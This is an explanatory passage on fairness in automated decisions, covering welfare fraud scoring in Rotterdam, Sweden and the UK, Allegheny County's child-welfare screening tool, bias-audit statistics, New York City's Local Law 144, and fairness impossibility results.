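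These results do not directly test the biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, because their model answered an invented person instead of playing one. Experiments with invented users can show that a model is capable of treating two people differently, but not how often real users trigger that behaviour. The prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected would allow a more realistic test, since they are public and include each writer's social class. A researcher could submit them to current models without any biography, have people grade the answers, and compare the grades for lower- and upper-class users who had asked for similar things.

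## Fraud and risk scores for people who claim public benefits

People who live on public benefits can't opt out of the fraud scores that many welfare agencies calculate for them, whereas someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask again or look elsewhere.

These scores affect the poor however the model is trained, because a benefits agency scores only the people who claim from it. Tax authorities use risk scores too, but every false accusation that results from a benefits model affects a claimant. Agencies also hold far more data on people who use public services. In Denmark, the official in charge of detecting welfare fraud increased the number of state databases her agency can access from three to nine, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website. The databases cover taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship.

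### From old investigations to new ones

A welfare agency has fraud labels only for people it has already investigated, and the way it chose those people can distort the labels. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often. Investigators check 100 women whom neighbours have reported and find 40 offenders, then check 100 men at random and find 10. A model trained on these 200 cases will rate women as four times as risky, even though the two groups differed only in how they were selected. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, considers this kind of distortion very likely in the Dutch city of Rotterdam.

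The labels also tend to combine fraud with honest mistakes. A cleaner who forgets to report an extra shift may get the same label as someone who claims for a child who doesn't exist. People who have irregular hours or several employers, or who don't speak the language well, presumably make more of these mistakes, so a model may give them high scores even if they rarely cheat.

A high score usually sends the case to an official, who may ask for bank statements, visit the claimant's home or hold back a payment until the check is finished. The result of the check then becomes a training label for the next model, which can start a feedback loop like the one in hiring. The harm can be far worse when no official reviews the case. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system for unemployment benefits that accused over 60,000 people of fraud in two years without human review. *We All Hate AI*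 (Holloway, 2026) reports that the state's auditor later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

### Why most people with high scores are honest

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 2% commit fraud. Its score flags 70% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones.

200 × 0.70 = 140 true alarms

9,800 × 0.10 = 980 false alarms

Only 140 of the 1,120 people flagged (12.5%) have committed fraud. The score is still much better than chance, since checking 1,120 people at random would uncover about 22 frauds. But honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

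Suppose the claimants belong to two groups of 5,000 with the same amount of fraud, and the score wrongly flags three times as many honest people in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 5% |
| Honest claimants flagged | 735 | 245 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Share of flagged people who committed fraud | 9% | 22% |

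The totals are still 140 true and 980 false alarms, so an agency that looks only at totals won't notice the difference between the groups. If the agency scores everyone once a year and the results are independent, 56% of honest people in group A will face at least one check within five years, compared with 23% in group B. In practice the inputs change slowly, so the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly.

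The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how fraud is defined. If 20% of claimants had broken a rule, the same score would produce 1,400 true and 800 false alarms, so 64% of alarms would be true. An agency that counts mistakes as fraud therefore makes its model look more accurate without improving it. In Rotterdam, about 21% of randomly checked recipients had broken some rule. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's figure of 2.2% for benefit fraud, but that is a share of spending, so it is not comparable with Rotterdam's share of recipients.

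### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an examination of the version of the scoring model used in 2020 and 2021. The city had given them the model and accidentally disclosed its training data.

The model had 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by up to nine questions and corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and relationships, along with caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits.

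The training data covered 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). Some were random checks, while others followed anonymous tips or came from campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the scores nearly three times as much as any other input, and younger people scored higher.

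Lighthouse Reports ran matched-pair tests on the whole dataset. In one test, it scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be among the highest-scoring 10%. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and language is a proxy for ethnicity.

Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the researchers changed only the number of children, people with one child were only 9% more common in that group than expected. Most of the difference therefore came from circumstances that accompany parenthood, such as having been in a long relationship. People with money problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them. These traits had a much larger effect in combination, and a migrant mother was over five times as likely to be flagged as a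 single Dutch man.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a broken rule in 21% of cases, checks chosen by the model would find one in about 32%, so about 680 of every 1,000 investigations would find no broken rule.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of individual investigations, so it could not test whether honest women or parents were flagged more often than honest men or people without children. Parents may have more changes to report and miss more of them. But the experiment shows that being a woman in itself raised a person's score, so differences in behaviour recorded in the other inputs cannot explain that increase.

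A Rotterdam alderman had claimed there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center. The city had written code to test for unequal treatment by sex, age and relationship status, but confirmed that it never used the code. It paused the model in 2021 after changing the inputs four times, and later accepted the journalists' main findings. Amsterdam then tried to build a fairer model.

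### Swedish parents with sick children

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. Parents at all income levels use this benefit, so richer and poorer claimants can be compared. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet compared them using 6,129 investigations from 2017. The agency's model had selected 5,082 of these, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The journalists knew the outcomes but not the model's inputs, the reverse of their position in Rotterdam.

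The table divides the figure for the first group by the figure for the second.

| | Women compared with men | Below-median earners compared with those above |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection | over 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Chance of selection for people who had made no mistake | over 1.7 | over 3 |
| Chance that a selected person had made a mistake | 0.93 | 1.09 |

The model disadvantaged women on all three measures. The random sample showed no sign that women made more mistakes than men, but it included only about 590 women and 460 men, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The results for income are mixed. Honest people on low incomes were over three times as likely to be selected, but investigators found mistakes slightly more often among the low earners the model selected than among the high earners it selected.

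Governments often prefer the last measure in the table, which shows how often a check is worthwhile, while critics prefer the comparison of false positive rates above it. The choice depends largely on whether a check does harm. Försäkringskassan argued that checks were harmless because an investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept if an investigation can delay money that a family needs. But the model selected only about one application in 190, so an honest woman's chance of selection was still below 1%.

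The agency also had a very permissive fairness procedure. A group failed the first test only if its share of the selected cases was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by over 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports points out that the agency could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, the model qualified as acceptable for use.

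Försäkringskassan had good reason to check claims for temporary parental benefit. Its *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) estimated from random samples that 13.8% of spending on the benefit in 2021 was incorrect. It classed 57% of the money lost through claimants' errors as deliberate. But Lighthouse Reports found that the agency counted any application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of faulty applications counted as fraud. A threshold of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%.

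Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the model was no longer in use, without deciding whether it had been lawful. The welfare agency said it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It had no plans to resume using the model, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

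With absence data, the agency can check a claim without knowing how often similar people make mistakes. If a parent claims benefit for Tuesday and her employer reports that she worked that day, the agency has evidence about her own claim. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a similar check on sickness benefit, which compares claims with employers' pay records. The agency is also piloting a predictive risk profile aimed at the 8% of people it believes are responsible for 80% of deliberate overpayments.

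### Benefit advances in the United Kingdom

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, can request an advance to cover bills until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests since 2021–22. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department trained the model on past claimants' data and fraud referrals. High-scoring requests go to an official, who approves or refuses them.

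Campaigners used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024, which found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP then published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. It reports how often the model referred each group and how often officials then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

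| Group | Comparison group | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

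The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals in the older group were correct little more than half as often. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the model still led to about 1.6 times as many refusals per application in the older group. The department could probably have stopped more fraud with the same number of checks by moving some of them to younger applicants. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is less informative, because most people that age can't claim Universal Credit and so they made up only 0.1% of the data.

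The department regards a disparity as a good sign if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too easy to pass because it ignores the size of the figures. The results for couples pass, even though the model referred couples nearly as often as single people and was right about them only a quarter as often.

The analysis doesn't cover sex because too few people with high scores had answered the department's optional equality questions. It is therefore unknown whether the model treats women worse than men.

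The department argues that the model does little harm to honest applicants. Those it refers for checks wait a median of one day longer for their money, though the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are. The department sensibly hides the scores from officials and also sends them randomly chosen cases, so they can't assume that everyone they check is suspicious. It found the model 2.9 times as effective as random selection, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

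The savings have been small. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the model had directly saved under £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials refused. Advances cost £800 million in 2024–25 alone. The department says the model helped to more than halve fraud on advances, but it has no programme of random checks to measure that fraud precisely. It estimated the fraud at £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and other controls may account for most of any fall.

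Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens, was more satisfied. After seeing classified information, it accepted in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The model's higher referral rate for foreign nationals may therefore come from other variables that correlate with nationality.

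The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and staff make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Random checks and caseworkers' choices

Agencies have a strong argument for scoring claimants. In the example with 10,000 claimants, finding 140 frauds by random checks would mean investigating 7,000 people, 6,860 of them honest. With the model, an agency would find the same number while investigating 980 honest people. Even group A, whose honest members the model wrongly flags more often, would be better off, with 735 of them investigated instead of 3,430.

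This assumes the agency wants to find a fixed amount of fraud. If it has staff for only 1,120 checks, random selection would reach about 549 honest people in each group. Without the model, group A would be better off and group B worse off, but most fraud would go undetected. So whether a model hurts the group it misjudges depends partly on whether the agency uses it to do fewer checks or to find more fraud with the same number.

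Checking everyone avoids unequal selection but can burden people even more. Before the UK department had the model and other automated controls, it required all Universal Credit claimants to attend an appointment in person to get an advance, according to DWP's transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model*. That must have been particularly hard for people who were ill or had young children.

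Caseworkers are not neutral either. People chose to run the campaigns against young men in particular Rotterdam neighbourhoods, and any prejudice behind those choices entered the model's training data. But human selection can also be accurate. About half of the people in that data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people checked at random and an implied 32% of those the model selected. Unless the city had added extra offenders to the data, its older methods apparently found more rule-breakers per check than the model did. A tip about a particular person contains information that no general score has, though an agency can't produce more tips on demand.

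In Sweden, the comparison favours the newer method. Försäkringskassan reports that its pilot led to larger repayment demands and a higher share of police reports than leads from its ordinary checks. It gives no figures, and the people reported to the police were not necessarily convicted.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best-studied comparison between a score and human judgement comes from child protection. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Its score, from 1 to 20, estimates the risk that a child will be placed in foster care within two years. The tool uses county records of earlier child-welfare cases, time in jail and publicly funded treatment for addiction or mental illness, among others. The first version also used records of welfare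 benefits.

Two mothers with the same depression can receive different risk scores after a neighbour reports their families. If one attends a public clinic, her treatment records can become an input to the score, while the other's private therapist sends nothing to the county. Virginia Eubanks called this "poverty profiling" in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Foster placement, which serves as the training label, is also only a proxy for abuse, because it records a decision by officials and courts.

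The tool's developers reply that hotline staff could already look up most of these records, and that a model weighs them more consistently than a person with a few minutes to decide. The tool scores only families whom someone has reported, and staff make the decision. County officials also argued that receiving benefits could lower a family's score. The developers compared the scores with hospital records to check that the tool measured more than officials' habits. High-scoring children were treated for injuries much more often, which is useful evidence that the scores reflect real danger, though poverty itself also raises the risk of injury.

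Staff who use the tool may produce smaller racial gaps than either the tool alone or staff without it, which would reconcile two studies that seem to conflict. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. Staff who used the score along with their own judgement reduced the gap to 9 points. Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers found that racial gaps in case openings and removals from home narrowed after the county introduced the tool.

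Staff also seem able to catch some of its mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that when a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow them than the correct ones. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that giving staff access to the tool reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by roughly 30%. Many of the children it protected were probably poor.

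Other places have had worse experiences. Illinois and Los Angeles County stopped using their child-welfare tools because of errors, according to Holloway. In Allegheny, Eubanks's objection about income remains largely untested. A fair test would compare families who use public services with similar families who pay for private ones, but the county has few records on families who pay privately.

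## Auditing a system for unequal outcomes

An audit for unequal outcomes measures whether a system treats some groups worse than others and tries to find out why. The calculations are mostly simple, but the necessary records are often missing, as in Allegheny County. Laws that call for audits also tend to be vague about what an audit involves, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

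### The steps of an audit

An auditor first has to settle which decision to examine and whom it affects. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview. Interview rates may differ between groups even if job offer rates don't, or the reverse. And if a platform showed the job advert mostly to men, an audit of the applicants won't reveal that.

The auditor then identifies each applicant's group and calculates the ratios between the groups' selection rates. If the rates differ, a statistical test estimates how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance alone.

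The last step is to look for the source of the gap, which may lie outside the model. Suppose a model selects half of all applicants for sales jobs and a tenth for research jobs, regardless of sex. If 100 women and 300 men apply for sales, and 300 women and 100 men apply for research, it selects 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The gap disappears when the auditor looks at each job separately. If a gap remains within a job, the auditor can change one input at a time and measure the effect on selection rates.

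### How single-trait audits miss older women

The employer's model produces these results for its 600 applicants.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 200 | 66 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Older men | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.97 |
| Younger men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.91 |
| Older women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.61 |

An auditor who compares only women and men finds that the model selected 28.7% of women and 30.7% of men for interviews, a ratio of 0.93. An auditor who compares only age groups finds that it selected 26% of older applicants and 31.5% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios are above 0.8, but the model selected older women at only 0.61 times the rate of younger women. Neither comparison shows this gap, because younger women raise the average for women and older men raise the average for older applicants.

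To test whether chance could explain the gap between older and younger women, the auditor can divide it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The result is 0.13/0.055, or about 2.3. If age made no difference among women, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

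That is fairly strong evidence if the auditor had planned to check older women. But four groups form six pairs, so an auditor who compares them all and reports the widest gap has had six chances to find a large gap by chance. The usual correction multiplies the 2% by six, which gives about 11%. Repeating the test on the next batch of applicants would then be wise.

### What small samples do to ratios

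A ratio from a small sample is very imprecise. A common 95% confidence interval, the Katz method, works with the ratio's logarithm:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/66 − 1/200)

For older women compared with younger women, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.94. With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.33 to 1.13, so the data would be compatible with no gap.

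Small samples also make fair systems look unfair. Suppose a model gives everyone the same 30% chance of selection. With 20 applicants in each of two groups, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one falls below 0.8 about 62% of the time. With 100 in each group this happens about 30% of the time, and with 1,000 about 0.1%. An auditor who relies on the 0.8 threshold without testing whether chance could explain the gap will therefore wrongly accuse many small employers. It is also a mistake to treat a gap as harmless because the sample is too small to rule out chance.

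### What an auditor can learn from outputs, outcomes and code

An auditor who has only the model's decisions and each applicant's group can calculate selection rates but can't tell whether the rejected applicants were suitable. If the auditor can also submit invented applications, they can run matched-pair tests.

Auditors can measure a model's errors by comparing its selections with applicants' actual performance. Suppose the employer gave all 600 applicants a work test, and 40 of the older women and 80 of the younger women passed. If the model selected 18 of those 40 and 60 of those 80, its true positive rates are 45% for older women and 75% for younger women, so it rejects capable older women far more often. Employers rarely have such data because of selective labels, meaning that they usually see only how the people they hired perform.

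With the training data and code, the auditor can look for the cause of a gap in outcomes. For example, the model might subtract points for long career breaks, and rerunning it without that input would show how much of the gap the deduction explains. The auditor could also check whether the label records ability or past managers' preferences. But calculating error rates also requires data on actual outcomes, which is why the journalists who had Rotterdam's welfare model could not compare error rates as they later did in Sweden.

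New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited, but the law does not specify what access auditors should have to the system, according to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined the 116 audits they could locate under that law and found that most did not report how much access the auditor had. They suggest that future laws could require an interface that lets auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's internal numbers.

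### When the records lack sex, age or income

Many hiring records lack applicants' age and income, and sex is often missing too. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked data on sex or race for some applicants, and a few lacked it for most.

Asking people is the obvious solution, but some won't answer. Suppose a model selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, while another 25 applicants leave the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues show how to find the range of possible results. If all x of the missing people belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between

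selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 36/125 to 61/125, or 29% to 49%. If the men's rate is unchanged, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.22. In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else. An auditor can narrow the range by finding out how many of the people who left the question blank were selected.

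Inferring a missing trait fills the blanks in the data but introduces wrong guesses, which usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model selects 40% of men and 31% of women, a ratio of 0.78, and the auditor guesses sex from first names. If there are equal numbers of men and women and 10% of each are guessed wrongly, the measured rates are 39.1% for men and 31.9% for women. The ratio rises to 0.82, so the model appears to pass a test with a threshold of 0.8.

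Guessing age from graduation years can err in either direction. Someone who finished a degree at 45 will look about 20 years younger than they are. Older applicants who omit their dates drop out of the comparison, and if omitting the dates helped them, the audit will overstate how badly older people do. New York City avoids these errors by forbidding inferred data, according to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but its audits therefore leave out anyone who didn't answer the demographic questions.

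Official records, such as tax returns, would give more exact ages and incomes, but private auditors can seldom get them. Matching users to these records also fails for some people, probably most often those who have changed their name or move often, including many married women and poor renters. Records can also be out of date. Last year's tax return will still show a good income for someone who lost a well-paid job in January.

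Auditors who can't get a person's income can use the average for their area, which they can look up with only a postcode. But not everyone in a poor district is poor. Suppose a model selects 30% of poor applicants and 50% of others, a ratio of 0.6. If 60% of applicants from one district are poor and 20% from another, the model selects 38% of applicants from the first and 46% from the second. The ratio between districts is 0.83, so comparing districts misses most of the gap. But if the model penalises the postcode itself, the gap between districts can be wider than the gap between poor people and everyone else.

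### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must report selection rates and ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

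The law doesn't require auditors to measure age or income, so an employer could comply without discovering the gap for older women in the example above. Research that Gerchick and colleagues cite suggests that industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law. Nearly all the audits they reviewed covered only the required groups.

When a tool scores applicants but leaves the employer to choose a cutoff, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1. But if the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before enforcement began that the measure could understate bias. They worked for Holistic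 AI, which sells these audits, so they stood to profit from the rules they criticised.

The rules also handle small groups badly. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude a group of nearly 20,000 people in an audit of a million. The city's example of an audit has 168 applicants, including two groups of four. Each group makes up 2.4% of the total, so the auditor can't leave it out under the 2% rule, even though one person changes its rate by 25 percentage points.

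A bad audit result has no automatic consequence under Local Law 144. An employer can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers also have much freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is therefore generally exempt, even if a competitor using the same software is covered.

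### Few published audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites as if looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have decided that their tools were exempt. Others may have sent notices by email or posted their audits where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can identify employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

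Some employers may also have withheld bad results. The fine for violating Local Law 144 is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day counting separately, so a year of violations could cost at most about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Lawyers may therefore advise that breaking the law is safer than publishing evidence for such a suit, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Even so, 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not from comparing women with men overall.

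DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. The city relied mainly on complaints, but received very few and had not looked into why. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, most calls did not reach the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

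The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found little wrong. The comptroller's office found 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to search systematically for violations that nobody had complained about.

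Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

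### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer or the software vendor normally hires the auditor. The auditor may not work for or have a financial interest in either company, but the city allows a vendor to commission an audit of its own product. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. For 13 of the 2023 reports, they also found a 2024 report, and almost all of these used the same auditor.

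An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to choose data or methods that make the client's tool look fair, and the rules leave room to do so. For example, when an employer has too little real data, the auditor may choose its own test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results provided no information about the tool. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, although clients could have kept failures private.

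Companies also pay the accountants who check their books, so payment by the client does not make an audit worthless. But accountants need licences and follow detailed standards, and hiring audits have few such requirements. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors also examine how the company manages the system and its risks. In their account of the comptroller's review, Timko and Schmidt predict stricter enforcement. They work for DCI, so the account also serves as advertising.

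### What a vendor's pooled data says about one employer

Vendors often combine data from many customers for a single audit. An employer may rely on that audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. The city sets no minimum contribution, and the customers need not be hiring for similar jobs.

Suppose a vendor's tool selects 40 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men for a warehouse, and 10 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men for a bank. Overall, it selects 25% of each sex, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1. At the bank alone the ratio is 0.4, but the bank can publish the pooled audit without mentioning that figure.

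*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found this pattern for race. The study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. The pooled results looked balanced, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where their group's ratio was below 0.8. Some of those positions would have fallen below 0.8 by chance, but with an average of over 2,300 applications per position, chance probably explains only part of the result.

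Readers of a published audit usually can't tell whose data it contains. Gerchick and colleagues found the same figures in audits posted by different employers. For example, reports on the vendor HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to share results from the same analyses. An audit that pools employers' data can still help a vendor find a fault that affects all its customers, and it provides larger samples for small groups. But an employer needs results for its own jobs to learn about its own hiring.

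### Language models against a commercial hiring model

Researchers can also use audit data to compare products. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. All the authors worked for Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

The researchers used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, taken from Eightfold's own bias audit data. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés before each model rated how well the applicant suited the job. An application counted as successful if it led to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. They then compared the share of each group that scored at or above the median.

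| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the smallest gaps by race, but GPT-4o had a smaller gap by sex. Match Score favoured women, giving 64% of them and 60% of men a score at or above the median, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured men by a similar margin. No model's ratio between the rates for women and men was below 0.8.

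The accuracy comparison may have favoured Eightfold's product, Match Score. If recruiters saw its ratings when they decided whom to interview, it was partly predicting decisions it had influenced. It had also learned from earlier hiring data, whereas the language models received only a prompt. Eightfold's customers might reasonably consider that training part of what they pay for.

Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps between groups in the language models' scores to bias, but the groups may have differed in how well their qualifications matched the jobs. The researchers knew which applications succeeded, so they could have compared true positive rates, but the paper reports only the share of each group that scored high. The language models are also several generations old. Eightfold's data did not include age, so the comparison cannot show how any of these models treats older women.

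## Correcting the data, the model or the decision

An audit usually finds several differences in how a system treats groups, and the operator should decide which of them to reduce before changing anything. When groups differ in how often they repay loans or break rules, a correction that closes one gap tends to open another.

### Why one correction cannot close every gap

Suppose a lender wants groups A and B to have the same true positive rate, the same false positive rate and the same share of approvals that turn out well. Call that share v, and let p be the share of a group's applicants who would repay. If N people apply, pN of them would repay, and the lender approves pN × (true positive rate) of those. Each good loan comes with (1 − v)/v bad ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of bad loans. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of applicants who would default, gives

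false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

In the table, v is 0.9 and the true positive rate is 75% in both groups.

| | Group A (p = 0.8) | Group B (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Would repay | 240 | 180 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 180 | 135 |
| Get a loan and default | 20 | 15 |
| Would default | 60 | 120 |
| **False positive rate** | 33% | 12.5% |

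The lender can bring A's false positive rate down to 12.5% only by changing another figure. It could approve just 28% of A's reliable applicants, or it could make A's approvals safer than B's, with 96% turning out well.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cutoff where the developer's statement held, the error rates had to differ.

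Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a cutoff. They asked for calibration in each group, and for equal average scores across groups both among people with good outcomes and among people with bad ones. Call those two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of good outcomes, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to

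b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

If p differs between the groups, the same a and b can satisfy this equation for both groups only when a = 1 and b = 0, which means perfect prediction.

All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of good outcomes. With equal shares, a lender could meet all three by giving every applicant the same score, but that score would not help the lender choose between them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. Their theorem applies whether a loan officer or a computer produces the scores.

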